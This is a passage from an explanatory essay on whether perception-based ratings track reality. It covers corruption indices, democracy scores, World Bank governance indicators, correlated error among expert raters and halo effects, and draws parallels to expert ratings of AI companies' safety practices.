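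He then compared the missing money with the opinions of 3,691 villagers. About 36% thought there was some chance of corruption in the project or refused to answer, which Olken treated as a sign of suspicion. His estimates imply that if the missing share had been 34% instead of 24%, the 36% would have risen to only about 37%. Errors in the engineers' measurements don't seem to explain this weak relationship, because correcting for them barely changed it.

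The villagers could still distinguish corruption in the road project from corruption in the village generally, and they noticed when officials had overstated the price of materials. But they couldn't tell when officials had overstated the quantity, which even an engineer would struggle to detect without digging up the road. Officials hid nearly all the missing money by overstating quantities, and they may well have known what villagers would notice.

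Perceptions were also wrong about which villages had more corruption. People in ethnically mixed villages perceived more corruption, but less money was missing there. Olken suggests that people in these villages trusted each other less and therefore watched the project more closely, which may have reduced corruption. Attendance at the meetings where officials accounted for the money was 22% higher in these villages, which fits his explanation but doesn't prove it.

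The same projects were part of an experiment on how to reduce corruption. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Olken reported that raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by eight percentage points. Getting more villagers to take part in monitoring had little average effect. Villagers' perceptions of corruption hardly changed in response to the audits, and inviting more people to meetings seemed, if anything, to increase suspicion. A government that relied on opinion surveys might therefore have abandoned the audits.

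### The favourable evidence from Europe

The best evidence for perception measures comes from *Do corruption measures have a perception problem?* (Charron, 2015). Charron surveyed 85,000 people in 24 European countries and compared the perceptions of those who had personally experienced corruption with the perceptions of those who hadn't, across countries and across regions within them. He also checked whether outside factors, such as the state of the economy, pushed perceptions away from experience, and compared expert ratings with citizens' perceptions and experiences.

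Agreement was very high in all three cases, and outside factors had little influence. Charron concludes that researchers may have exaggerated the problems with perception measures, though he accepts that the measures have some flaws.

His regional comparisons are particularly useful because it is hard to separate corruption from everything else that differs between countries such as Sweden and Romania. Two regions of Italy share a national government, a legal system and much of their news, so a difference in perceived corruption between them is less likely to come from the country's reputation.

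Gutmann and colleagues criticise Charron's survey mainly for not checking whether respondents had dealt with the relevant officials, and for asking whether people use bribes to get advantages they aren't entitled to, which is open to interpretation. These criticisms are fair, but both flaws would probably make experience and perceptions agree less, so they are a poor explanation for the close agreement Charron found. The number of countries is a bigger concern, because with only 24, a moderate bias in favour of democracies or fast-growing economies could easily go undetected.

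Some of the less favourable studies also contain evidence for Charron's view. Donchev and Ujhelyi found a simple correlation of 0.77, and Gutmann and colleagues found a modest effect of personal experience in every version of their analysis.

### Why the studies disagree

A likely reason is that some places are easier to tell apart than others. Among the EU countries in Gutmann and colleagues' data, the share of respondents reporting a bribe ranged from 2% in countries such as Denmark to 35% in Romania. Anyone with a rough idea of European corruption could rank Denmark and Romania correctly. In Razafindrakoto and Roubaud's eight cities, the share ranged only from 8% to 17%, so even well-informed experts could easily have ranked them wrongly.

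Donchev and Ujhelyi found that perceptions of corruption respond less to extra bribery where there is already a lot of it. People notice a rise from almost no bribery to some, but may miss an increase where bribery is already very common.

The country averages that Gutmann and colleagues published fit this explanation. Across the 23 countries in their table that belonged to the EU by 2016, the correlation between bribery and perceived corruption is about 0.68. Across 21 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, it is about 0.34, or 0.49 with Sudan included. Both groups are small, so the difference could be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as in the separate studies.

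Corruption scores also depend on who does the rating. Hawken and Munck (2011), in *Does the Evaluator Make a Difference?*, compared 23 measures of corruption from five kinds of rater for the same countries and years. Commercial risk agencies gave the harshest scores, followed by experts at non-profits and then business executives. Experts at development banks and members of the public were the most lenient. The largest gap, between the commercial agencies and the development banks, was 14.7% of the scale. Hawken and Munck estimate that 1.5–3% would be normal for raters of the same kind.

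The commercial agencies were relatively lenient towards western Europe and North America and relatively harsh towards Latin America and the former Soviet Union, so researchers can't correct their ratings with a single adjustment for all regions. Business executives were relatively lenient towards the former Soviet countries. A study that compares experts with citizens in one region may therefore get a different result from one that compares executives with citizens in another. Hawken and Munck had no independent measure of corruption, so their results don't show which raters are right.

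How closely perceptions match experience may also depend on the subject. *Perceptions and experiences in Madagascar* compares the two for corruption, criminal violence and discrimination within one country. They were only weakly related for corruption and violence, but more closely related for discrimination.

### Grand corruption and hidden bribes

Defenders of the indices can fairly reply to most of these studies that surveys of ordinary people miss grand corruption, such as a minister who sells contracts or a company that pays for a change in the law. The surveys can count petty bribes, such as a payment to a police officer or a clerk, but the indices are supposed to cover both kinds of corruption, so a country with few petty bribes can deserve a bad score. This could partly explain why Americans perceive so much corruption. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud accept the point and write that their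 result doesn't directly refute the World Bank's index.

Some evidence points the other way. Donchev and Ujhelyi's survey of firms should come closer to measuring large-scale corruption, but perceptions matched it no better. Gutmann and colleagues note little support for the idea that petty and grand corruption occur in different countries. Olken measured theft from a public project rather than bribery, though the project was a village road, which is much smaller than a national defence contract.

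None of these studies directly measured grand corruption at the top of a government, so they can't show whether the indices track it. The reply also doesn't apply to Razafindrakoto and Roubaud's experts, who were guessing the answers to a question about everyday corruption.

The other common objection is that people hide the bribes they have paid. *Pitfalls in measuring corruption with citizen surveys* (2024), from the anti-corruption research centre U4, gives the example of Spain, where 89% of people called corruption widespread and about 1% reported direct experience of it. The article suggests both figures may be wrong. People know bribery is illegal, and they report more of it, sometimes much more, when the survey makes them feel more anonymous.

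Political loyalty can also bias answers to perception questions. In one experiment that U4 describes, government supporters gave more favorable answers about corruption than opponents did. Asking about party politics beforehand widened the gap by half.

Hidden bribes could explain the whole gap in the African study only if three-quarters of victims had denied their experience. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud argue that fear of the government can't explain such denials. In Togo, which had an authoritarian government, fewer than 10% of respondents said that democracy worked well, compared with an average of 61% across the eight countries. People willing to criticise their democracy to an official statistician are probably not too frightened to mention a bribe. In *'Fear of the State' in governance surveys?*, Calvo, Razafindrakoto and Roubaud (2019) also found no systematic self-censorship when African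 state agencies asked about governance. But people may still keep quiet about bribes because they are ashamed, or because they offered the bribe themselves.

Some people who pay bribes don't admit it in surveys, just as some AI incidents go unreported. Countries can still be compared fairly if the share who hide it is the same everywhere, but not if it varies. Suppose 20% of people pay bribes in each of two countries. If 80% of them admit it in one country and 30% in the other, the survey results will be 16% and 6%, and a perception index that correctly rates the countries as equal will look wrong.

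Even so, experience surveys can detect large changes. In repeated surveys in Madagascar's capital, reported bribery fell between 1995 and 2001, then doubled within a year during the crisis that followed a disputed presidential election. Respondents hiding bribes could explain the doubling only if they had suddenly become much more honest.

### Has democracy declined around the world?

Political scientists have a similar dispute about democracy. Many believe it has been eroding around the world, and much of the evidence comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project in which experts rate individual countries. In the 2010s, V-Dem averaged about 11 experts per country.

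In 2023, Andrew Little and Anne Meng compared experts' ratings of democracy with more objective indicators, such as how well governing parties do in elections. The objective indicators showed little sign of the global decline seen in the ratings. Little and Meng considered two explanations. Leaders may have learned to undermine democracy in ways that the objective indicators miss, or experts may have become more sensitive to threats as media coverage of them increased. They thought both could be true, but argued that expert bias probably explained at least part of the difference.

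Defenders of expert ratings prefer the first explanation. If a president's friends buy up the television stations, a list of cancelled elections and jailed journalists would not show it, but an expert who follows the country would notice. This is a strong argument for asking experts, but it also makes their ratings hard to check, because defenders can treat a fall in the objective indicators as confirming the decline and explain the lack of a fall by saying the decline is subtle.

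The two sides may also disagree less about the figures than it seems. Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues (2024), in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, point out that the average V-Dem score across countries has stayed fairly constant since 1990, much like Little and Meng's indicators. For its most alarming recent claims, V-Dem counts people instead of countries. India has almost 18% of the world's population, so its decline can outweigh improvements in many small countries. The average person can therefore live under a less democratic government than before even if the average country is no less democratic.

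Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues also looked for signs that experts are biased. Most of the team belongs to Bright Line Watch, a group that regularly asks political scientists at American universities to rate democracy from 0 to 100, and they acknowledge that they may share this bias. They reasoned that if alarming news or self-selection makes experts gloomier, the most involved experts should be the gloomiest.

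They found no such pattern. People who took part in many of the surveys rated American democracy about the same as those who took part in only one. In October 2022, political scientists who didn't use Twitter gave it an average of 65, those who used Twitter but rarely posted about American democracy gave it 68, and those who posted about it at least weekly gave it 66. Experts whom V-Dem had invited to rate countries were more positive than the others about 12 of the 13 countries the team asked about, including the US, and those willing to work for V-Dem were more positive about all 13. Experts as a whole rated American democracy about 10 points higher than the public did.

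These results count against the idea that V-Dem attracts unusually pessimistic experts. They are much weaker evidence on whether the whole profession has become more pessimistic, which is closer to what Little and Meng suspected. If every political scientist had started scoring the same conduct five points lower in 2015, every comparison between groups of experts would have come out the same. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues concede this. They also note that their surveys began in 2017, after the bias may have set in, and deal mostly with the US. Very few of the V-Dem experts in their sample had rated the country they specialise in.

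The comparison with the public isn't decisive either, because experts can be more optimistic than the public and still too pessimistic. The experts' answers on 30 specific democratic principles were also much closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'. That could reflect political bias, or Democrats could have been better judges of those principles.

A better test would compare countries that experts downgraded with similar countries that kept their ratings. Governing parties in the downgraded countries should later become harder to vote out than those in the other countries if the experts detected subtle erosion, but not if they had only become gloomier. The test would take years, because elections can stay competitive for a long time while a government weakens the courts and the press.

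### When perceptions track reality

Perceptions seem most reliable for large differences between countries, such as Denmark and Romania, which most raters can tell apart. There is much less reason to trust how they rank countries with similar scores. The African experts' guesses also show that people can be right that a problem is common but wrong about its frequency by a factor of four.

Perception surveys also work better when raters can see what they are rating. Javanese villagers knew what gravel cost but not how much of it was under the road. Similarly, reviewers of AI companies can read a published safety policy but usually can't see whether staff follow it. The companies know which parts reviewers can see, as the people being judged in the villages did.

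Changes over time are even harder to measure through perceptions. The audits in Indonesia reduced theft but had little effect on what villagers believed about corruption, and in the dispute over democracy, nobody has yet distinguished changes in governments from changes in the experts who rate them. A perception measure that ranks countries fairly well in one year may therefore be a poor way to find out whether a reform has worked.

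Agreement between raters isn't enough to show that their perceptions are accurate. The African experts' guesses matched the World Bank's index far better than they matched what people in the eight cities had experienced.

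## How independent are expert raters of one another?

The African experts' guesses may have matched the World Bank's corruption index because the experts and the index's raters knew about kinds of corruption that the survey missed, or because they had all absorbed the same national reputations. The difference matters because averaging cancels only the mistakes that raters make independently. Shared mistakes, which statisticians call correlated error, stay in the average however many raters there are.

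### How the World Bank combines 35 sources

The corruption index is one of six Worldwide Governance Indicators. The others cover the rule of law, regulation, political stability, the effectiveness of government, and citizens' ability to choose their government and hold it to account. Kaufmann and Kraay (2024), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, explain that the World Bank builds the indicators from 35 existing sources and collects no new data for them. Eleven of the sources are surveys of households or firms, and 24 are expert ratings from non-profits, companies that sell risk assessments, and public bodies such as development banks.

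For each indicator, the model treats every source as an imperfect reading of one hidden quantity:

*y*(*c*, *k*) = *α*(*k*) + *β*(*k*) × [*g*(*c*) + *ε*(*c*, *k*)]

Here *y* is the score that source *k* gives country *c*, *g* is the country's true quality of governance, and *ε* is the source's error about that country. Across countries, *g* has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The constants *α* and *β* adjust for each source's own scale. If a source scores every country too low by the same amount, *α* accounts for that, so *ε* covers only errors about particular countries.

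Kaufmann and Kraay then average the rescaled scores, giving more weight to more precise sources. A source's precision is 1/*σ*², where *σ*² is the variance of its errors. Its weight is its precision divided by one plus the total precision of all the country's sources.

Suppose three sources have error variances of 0.25, 1 and 1, and their rescaled scores for a country are −1.4, −0.7 and −0.7. Their precisions are 4, 1 and 1, so the weights are 4/7, 1/7 and 1/7, and the estimate is −1.0. The weights add up to 6/7 rather than 1, which pulls the estimate slightly towards the world average. The 90% margin of error is 1.64/√7, or about 0.62.

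The margin of error is correct only if the sources' errors are independent. If one source rates Kenya too generously, another source must be no more likely to do the same. With the published margins, the 90% intervals of two countries do not overlap in 61% of comparisons. If the sources share errors, the true margins are wider and some of those differences may not be real.

### Why agreement isn't enough

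Nobody can observe *g*, so nobody can measure a source's errors directly. The World Bank therefore infers precision from agreement, giving more weight to sources that correlate strongly with the others. This makes sense if errors are independent, since the truth is then the only thing the sources have in common.

With shared errors, the inference fails. If two sources have the same error variance and their errors correlate at *r*, their scores correlate at (1 + *rσ*²)/(1 + *σ*²). Two very different pairs of sources can therefore agree equally well:

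| | Shared knowledge | Partly shared mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error variance of each source | 0.25 | 1 |
| Correlation between their errors | 0 | 0.6 |
| Correlation between their scores | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Error variance of their average | 0.125 | 0.8 |

The second pair's average has more than six times the error variance, but someone who saw only the scores couldn't tell the pairs apart. Kaufmann and Kraay acknowledge this problem and give an extreme example, where one source copies another, so the two are really one source.

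### How many independent raters is a panel worth?

Suppose a panel has *n* raters whose errors all have variance *σ*², and any two raters' errors correlate at *r*. The variance of the sum of their errors is *nσ*² for the individual raters plus *n*(*n* − 1)*rσ*² for the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the error variance of the panel's average:

*σ*² × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

The average of *m* independent raters would have an error variance of *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent raters the panel is worth:

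*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

Seven raters at *r* = 0.5 are equivalent to 7/4, or 1.75, independent raters. The table uses purely illustrative correlations to show the equivalent number for the seven reviewers of the AI Safety Index, the World Bank's 35 sources, and the 163 experts who rated lack of transparency in the Delphi study.

| Raters | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
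| 7 | 7 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| 35 | 35 | 8.0 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 163 | 163 | 9.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

A panel of any size is worth at most 1/*r* independent raters. Even at *r* = 0.1, which would be hard to notice, the limit is ten.

Shared errors also make a panel look more precise than it is, as with the five experts who had all read the same newspaper article. For seven raters whose errors are correlated at *r* = 0.5, the standard error calculated from the spread of their ratings would typically be about a third of the correct one.

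The formula assumes that the errors of every pair of raters are equally correlated. If six raters make identical errors and a seventh is independent, the average of all seven is only as accurate as the average of 1.3 independent raters, because the six identical errors get six-sevenths of the weight. Dropping five of the six would raise that number to 2, so adding experts can make an average less accurate.

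If every reviewer of AI companies is too strict by the same amount, this shared error lowers all the scores but doesn't change the ranking. But the ranking can be wrong if the reviewers all misjudge one company, perhaps because they believed the same press release.

### Sources that consult one another

Knack (2007) argues in *Measuring Corruption* that many of the World Bank's sources clearly aren't independent. World Bank staff often adjusted their country ratings to fit other organisations' assessments, and commercial raters often consulted each other.

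Knack's most striking example is the International Country Risk Guide, a commercial product that normally changed very few of its corruption ratings each month. It changed one in October 2001 and more than 50 in November. The correlation between its ratings and Transparency International's index, published that June, jumped from 0.72 to 0.91. The guide's publisher didn't respond to his repeated requests for an explanation. The new ratings may have been more accurate, but they were probably no longer independent of the index. The World Bank used both the guide and most of the sources behind Transparency International's index, so it may have counted some opinions twice.

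Shared errors can also reduce the weight given to better evidence. One of the sources for eastern Europe and central Asia was a survey that asked businesses how much firms like theirs paid in bribes, which is closer to a measure of experience than most of the other sources. In the 2002 and 2004 indices, the survey got 1/24 of the weight of *Nations in Transit*, an expert rating of mostly the same countries, because it agreed less with the other sources. It may have deserved the low weight, but it would also have received it if the businesses were right and the experts shared a mistake. Knack suggests giving each type of source equal weight instead, so that several similar expert ratings can't outweigh a survey.

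He also concedes that nobody can determine how dependent the sources are. His examples show that sharing happened, but they don't give a value for *r*.

### The World Bank's tests

Kaufmann and Kraay take some precautions against copying. They exclude Transparency International's index, which is itself a compilation, and they have dropped sources that began to rely explicitly on other ratings.

Kaufmann and Kraay also looked for signs of hidden copying. They reasoned that commercial raters might share errors with each other but were less likely to share them with executives who answer business surveys. For every year since 2005, they compared the correlations among four commercial raters with the correlations between those raters and two surveys of executives. For five of the six indicators, the commercial raters agreed with each other no more than they agreed with the executives. Their agreement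 with each other also didn't increase over time, as it should have if they were gradually adjusting to one another. Kaufmann and Kraay conclude that there is no clear evidence of correlated errors, though they call their results "suggestive, not conclusive".

This is decent evidence that the commercial raters weren't simply copying each other after 2005. It is weaker evidence against shared errors in general, since analysts and executives may read the same business press. Knack points out that one of the two surveys, the World Economic Forum's, seeks executives with international experience and asks them to compare their country with a world standard. Some may look up the rankings before they answer.

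The correlations could also be equal despite shared errors if the executives are better judges than the commercial raters. Suppose the true scores have a variance of 1, the survey errors a variance of 0.25, and the commercial raters' errors a variance of 1. If the commercial raters' errors correlate with each other at about 0.26, but not with the executives' errors, then the commercial ratings will correlate at about 0.63 both with each other and with the surveys. The test would not detect the shared errors, although the four commercial raters would provide only as much information as about 2.2 independent ones.

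In a second test, Kaufmann and Kraay gave every source the same weight. The results for 2023 correlated with the published indicators at 0.97 or more. Fewer than 5% of countries moved outside their published 90% interval on four of the indicators, but 24% did on political stability and 17% on the rule of law. The choice of weights makes little difference to most countries' scores. But equal weighting doesn't remove errors that the sources share, and the test can't show whether the published margins are wide enough.

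Tarverdi and Magnusson (2020), in *Measuring governance*, changed the model to allow for correlated errors within clusters of sources. Their estimates differed from the World Bank's by a statistically significant amount, and using them could change the conclusions of two highly cited papers. This is compatible with the high correlations in the equal-weights test, because two versions of an index can give similar scores for most countries and still differ enough to change a borderline result in a study that uses them.

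### Four definitions of the rule of law

Indices that are supposed to measure different things should disagree to some extent. Versteeg and Ginsburg's *Measuring the Rule of Law* (2017) compared four major indices that define and measure the rule of law differently. Three of the four correlated with one another at more than 0.95. All four also correlated highly with each other and with a widely used measure of corruption.

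If two indices correlate at 0.95 and have equally large independent errors, those errors and the differences between the indices' definitions can together account for only about 5% of the variation in each. Either the different definitions hardly matter in practice, or the indices agree for some other reason.

Versteeg and Ginsburg suggest that rule-of-law indices may all capture something broader, such as whether officials treat people impartially. But they attribute the agreement among the indices to how they measure the rule of law, with reliance on expert perceptions and limited information as a possible cause. An expert who knows little about a country's courts might plausibly rely on a general sense of how well the country works. But good courts and honest officials also tend to occur in the same countries, so the correlations can't show how much of the agreement comes from raters relying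 on the same general impressions.

### What changed in December 2025

The World Bank has since revised the indicators under new management, and *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes the new method. The Bank added three household surveys, the Arab Barometer, the Asian Barometer and the Eurobarometer, and dropped three other sources, so the total is still 35. One of the dropped sources was a US State Department report on human trafficking, which the Bank excluded because a single national government produced it.

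The old model set the world average to zero every year, so it couldn't show governance improving or worsening worldwide. The new model lets the average change and keeps each source's scale and precision constant over time. It also converts the results to a scale from 0 to 100. A hypothetical country would get 0 if every global source gave it the worst possible score, and 100 if every global source gave it the best. The team recalculated all results back to 1996.

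The new surveys may make the evidence somewhat more independent, since most people who answer a household survey have probably never seen a governance index. But the formula for the weights is unchanged and still relies on independent errors. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that some expert assessments may overlap with others, and they still exclude those that explicitly use existing ratings.

The sensitivity analysis left out each source in turn, and the results correlated with the full version at 0.96 or more. This shows that no single source drives the scores, but it isn't evidence that the sources are independent, because it doesn't test for correlated errors. If several sources share a mistake, for example because they copied each other, removing one of them leaves the mistake in place and the results barely change.

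### National and foreign experts

Similar backgrounds can also lead raters to make the same errors. For *National Identity and Democracy Ratings* (2024), Bush and Platas asked Ugandan and foreign experts in 2019 to rate Uganda using the 25 questions that the American non-profit Freedom House uses to rate countries' freedom. The Ugandans rated their country about 11 points higher on a 100-point scale. The foreign experts' average was on the border between "not free" and "partly free", while the Ugandans' was well within "partly free".

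This could affect aid, since a US aid programme requires a civil liberties score above 25. The foreign experts' average was 26 and the Ugandans' was 34.

Bush and Platas examined almost 2,300 V-Dem raters in 180 countries. On 57 of 71 indicators, national and foreign experts' ratings of the same country and year differed significantly. National experts were more positive on 43 of these and more critical on 14, so patriotism alone doesn't explain the difference. National experts' single overall scores for democracy averaged about seven points higher, but this gap disappeared among experts rating the same country. An earlier study of corruption ratings found few signs of national bias, but the same experts overestimated bribery in Africa fourfold, so experts with little national bias can still share other errors.

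National and foreign experts may differ partly because they use different information. In the V-Dem data, national experts were more likely to draw on government documents and personal experience, while foreign experts relied more on international news and reports. The two groups may also disagree about what democracy is. When Bush and Platas described an imaginary country where a man plans to vote against the government in a regular election, foreign experts rated its freedom at 3.3 out of 4 on average, while Ugandans rated it at 2.5.

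Nobody knows Uganda's true score, but if both groups were rating the same thing, at least one group's average must be wrong by 5.5 points or more. Surveying more experts from that group wouldn't fix this. A panel that included both groups would at least reveal the disagreement.

### What AI raters share

There appears to be no published estimate of *r* for experts on AI risk or AI companies. The organisers of the main ratings do describe some of what their raters share, while other routes are only plausible:

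| What raters may share | Where | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SaferAI's indicators and evidence | AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings | Documented |
| AI Lab Watch's tracking of safety research | AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch | Documented |
| The same evidence sheets | Reviewers for the AI Safety Index | Documented |
| One another's ratings and comments | Delphi panel, after the first round | Documented |
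| News and reports read independently | All expert panels | Possible |
| Other organisations' published scores | Reviewers for the AI Safety Index | Possible |
| Private discussions of grades | Reviewers for the AI Safety Index | Possible |

The Future of Life Institute took evidence, but not grades, from SaferAI and AI Lab Watch. It started from AI Lab Watch's tracking of safety research and added newer papers and more companies. If SaferAI misread a company's framework, the mistake could still end up in both SaferAI's rating and the Institute's unless a reviewer checked the original. Agreement between the two ratings is therefore weaker confirmation than if each organization had gathered its own evidence.

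The common evidence sheets help because reviewers who searched for themselves might find more about some companies than about others. But if a sheet omits something important, all the reviewers may miss it. The Future of Life Institute, for example, added an explanation of Chinese regulation so that reviewers who might not know it well wouldn't judge Chinese companies by American and European assumptions. This probably makes the grades fairer, but it also gives every reviewer the same account of Chinese regulation.

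The AI Safety Index also averages six domain grades, and the same reviewer can grade several domains. A reviewer who misjudges a company in one domain may misjudge it in others, and then averaging the domains removes less error than it would if the errors were independent. Kaufmann and Kraay decline to combine their own six indicators into one, partly because many of the same sources contribute to several indicators, so errors may be correlated across them.

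In the Delphi study, the organisers shared the experts' answers with the group. This can improve the estimates if, for example, one expert knows about a test result that the others have missed. But it can also produce agreement without any new knowledge. Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 5, 10, 20, 30 and 60%, for an average of 25%. If each sees the average and moves halfway towards it, their new answers are 15, 17.5, 22.5, 27.5 and 42.5%. The average is still 25%, but the confidence interval is half as wide.

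The organisers of a Delphi study could measure this effect by withholding the other experts' answers from a random half of the experts until they had given a second rating. If ratings converged only among the experts who saw the answers, the feedback must have caused the convergence. To find out whether the feedback also made those experts more accurate, the organisers would need questions whose answers they could later check.

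## Do reputation and overall impressions distort expert ratings?

If raters all admire the same company, they can make the same mistake without consulting one another. The company's reputation may raise its grades even for things none of them can observe. This would be a halo effect, which psychologists have studied since Edward Thorndike examined army officers' ratings of their soldiers in 1920.

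### Thorndike's officers

Thorndike asked two commanding officers to rate soldiers' physique, intellect, leadership and personal qualities such as loyalty. Wikipedia's *Halo effect* quotes his complaint that the correlations between the ratings were "too high and too even". Three other raters' scores for physique had average correlations of 0.31 with those for intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character.

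It is hard to see why strong soldiers should be so much cleverer than weak ones. The three figures are also suspiciously similar, since physique probably matters more for leading troops than for being honest. The officers seem to have formed a general opinion of each man and let it influence every rating.

For other pairs of qualities, it is harder to judge whether a high correlation between ratings is an error. Intelligent soldiers may really make better leaders, so a high correlation between those two ratings could be accurate. Psychologists call a real relationship between qualities "true halo" and one that raters imagine or exaggerate "illusory halo".

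A simple model shows why the ratings alone can't separate the two. Suppose two qualities have a true correlation of *ρ*, and a rater moves each rating a fraction *w* of the way towards the average of the two. The average stays the same, but the difference between the ratings shrinks. If both qualities vary equally and the rater makes no other errors, the correlation between the ratings is

*r* = [(1 + *ρ*) − (1 − *w*)²(1 − *ρ*)] / [(1 + *ρ*) + (1 − *w*)²(1 − *ρ*)]

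Very different raters can produce the same correlation of 0.94:

| True correlation | How far the rater moves each rating towards the average |
| --- | --- |
| 0.94 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 47% |
| 0.6 | 65% |
| 0 | 82% |

In the laboratory experiment reported in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people watched and rated sets of videotapes. Researchers made the true correlation between the qualities being rated strong in some sets and weak in others. The correlations between the ratings varied much less than the true correlations, and only extreme differences between the tapes had a reliable effect. Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, found that the size of halo error was unrelated to the true correlation. So even if you know that two qualities are correlated, you can't infer how much raters have exaggerated the correlation.

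The best evidence on the size of the effect comes from ratings of employees. *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?* (Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones, 2005) combined 90 years of studies and estimated that halo inflated the correlations between different aspects of performance by 33% when supervisors did the rating and by 63% when colleagues did. A true correlation of 0.5 would therefore appear as 0.67 in supervisors' ratings and 0.82 in colleagues' ratings. After adjusting for halo and three other kinds of error, a general factor still explained 60% of the variation in performance, so some people really are better at most parts of their job, although raters exaggerate how much better.

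*Nature and consequences of halo error*, a critical review, concluded that true and illusory halo remained confounded. It suggested that applied researchers stop using halo measures as outcomes in their studies.

### Does economic growth make governments look better?

The same problem came up in a dispute about the World Bank's governance indicators. Marcus Kurtz and Andrew Schrank argued in the *Journal of Politics* that raters give governments credit for a booming economy. They tested this on the government effectiveness indicator for about 100 countries. Among countries with similar incomes, education and populations, those whose economies had grown faster in the previous two years got better ratings.

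Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2006), who created the indicators, replied in *Growth and Governance* that the finding was fragile. They first repeated the test for all six indicators in each of seven years, making 42 tests. Recent growth predicted significantly better ratings in 32 of them, including all seven for government effectiveness but only three for corruption.

They then changed two things. They used the logarithm of income, which has a more nearly linear relationship with governance ratings. They also replaced the measure of education with secondary school enrolment, which let them include about 150 countries. Most of the effect disappeared:

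| Ratings after faster growth | About 100 countries | About 150 countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significantly better | 32 tests | 6 tests |
| No significant difference | 10 tests | 29 tests |
| Significantly worse | 0 tests | 7 tests |

This badly weakens the case for a general growth halo. But Kaufmann and colleagues changed the formula and the sample together, so readers can't tell which change mattered. If adding countries made the difference, the original 100 could still have a halo, perhaps because raters follow those economies more closely. Kaufmann and colleagues reasonably reply that it is up to Kurtz and Schrank to explain why a halo would affect only some countries.

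Kurtz and Schrank objected that school enrolment is partly a result of effective government. Kaufmann and colleagues thought this supported their case. If enrolment reflects how good a government really is, controlling for it helps to remove the true differences between governments, which should make any halo effect easier to see in what remains.

Kaufmann and colleagues also offered an explanation for the original result that doesn't involve a halo effect. Good government may help a country grow over decades, and countries that have grown quickly for 20 years have often grown quickly in the last two. When the researchers added 20-year growth to the original test, recent growth was statistically significant in only one of the five years they checked. Its estimated effect fell by between 40% and 73% but stayed positive in all five years, so a smaller halo effect is still possible.

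Twenty years of growth could also give a government an undeserved good reputation. To address this, Kaufmann and colleagues used a measure of how professional a country's civil service is, which Kurtz and Schrank had praised as unlikely to suffer from perception bias. Long-run growth predicted that measure too. This is good evidence that growth and competent government are correlated, though it comes from only 31 countries and doesn't show that the correlation is as strong as the ratings imply.

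Growth may also improve governments, as Kurtz and Schrank concluded. If it does so quickly enough, some of the higher ratings after a boom are accurate.

Even if the original effect were entirely due to a halo, it would explain only 1.6–5.6% of the variation between countries in ratings of government effectiveness. That hardly matters when comparing Denmark with Somalia, but it matters more when following a single country over time. The estimates imply that five extra percentage points of annual growth would raise a country's rating by 0.13 to 0.29 standard deviations, compared with a typical standard error of about 0.25. A government's rating could therefore rise during a boom and fall in a recession even if the government had not changed.

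### Do rich countries get a bonus?

A halo from wealth would be a bigger problem, because governance ratings correlate with income per person at about 0.8. Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2005), in *Measuring Governance Using Cross-Country Perceptions Data*, worked out how strong such a halo would have to be. They treat a country's rating *g\** as its true quality of governance *g* plus an error *u*. If *y* is income and *s* is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from error, then

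corr(*g\**, *y*) = √(1 − *s*) × corr(*g*, *y*) + √*s* × corr(*u*, *y*)

Suppose the true correlation between governance and income is 0.6, and the halo effect raises the observed correlation to 0.8. Based on the published margins of error, about 6% of the variance in governance ratings is error. Those errors would then have to correlate with income at almost 0.9. If the standard errors are really twice as large as published, error makes up 25% of the variance, and the required correlation falls to just under 0.6.

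Kaufmann and colleagues consider both figures implausibly high. The first probably is, but the second seems plausible. A halo from wealth is by definition an error that rises with income, so you might expect a correlation of 0.6 if many raters treat wealth as a sign of good government. The larger errors are also the more relevant case, because a halo that raters share would make the published margins too narrow. But some raters lean the other way. One commercial rating company told Kaufmann and colleagues that it deliberately marks down rich countries that could afford to reduce corruption but don't.

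The calculation applies only to income. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that a much weaker halo from recent growth could still distort the results, because growth and governance are only modestly correlated.

They tested for political bias more cleanly, by checking whether the difference between an expert rating and a survey of firms in the same country depended on the government's ideology. Real differences between countries should affect both ratings and so largely cancel out. Most sources showed no bias. The exception was the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, which placed countries with right-of-centre governments 7 to 10 percentile points higher than those with centrist ones. The method works only if the second rating is free of the bias being tested, so it wouldn't detect a growth halo if a boom impressed executives and experts equally.

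Kaufmann and colleagues also found it reassuring that their different indicators correlate highly across countries. Kurtz and Schrank reply in a later conference paper, *Conceptualizing and Measuring Institutions*, that this is "assuming what needs to be proven", since the correlations mean little unless the indicators are valid. They are right, because high correlations can also be a sign of error. Thorndike became suspicious of his officers' ratings because those for different qualities agreed too well.

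### How a published ranking affects the next one

Reputation can also come from earlier ratings. The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* asks senior administrators to rate other colleges and uses their answers in its college rankings. An administrator can't know hundreds of colleges well, but can easily look up last year's ranking.

In *U.S. News & World Report College Rankings*, Bastedo and Bowman (2010) found that published rankings significantly affected how administrators later assessed colleges. The effect remained after they accounted for changes in the colleges' quality and administrators' earlier opinions of them.

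A new ranking provides a better test, because nobody has seen it before it first appears. Bowman and Bastedo (2010), in *Anchoring effects in world university rankings*, studied the first three years of the *Times Higher Education Supplement* world rankings. The first year's ranks influenced universities' reputations in later surveys, but the second year's ranks had no detectable effect on reputations in the third. Early reputations also didn't predict how the ranks would change, as they might have if academics had noticed improvements before the rankings reflected them. Bowman and Bastedo consider this strong evidence of anchoring, in which people hold on to the first figure they see.

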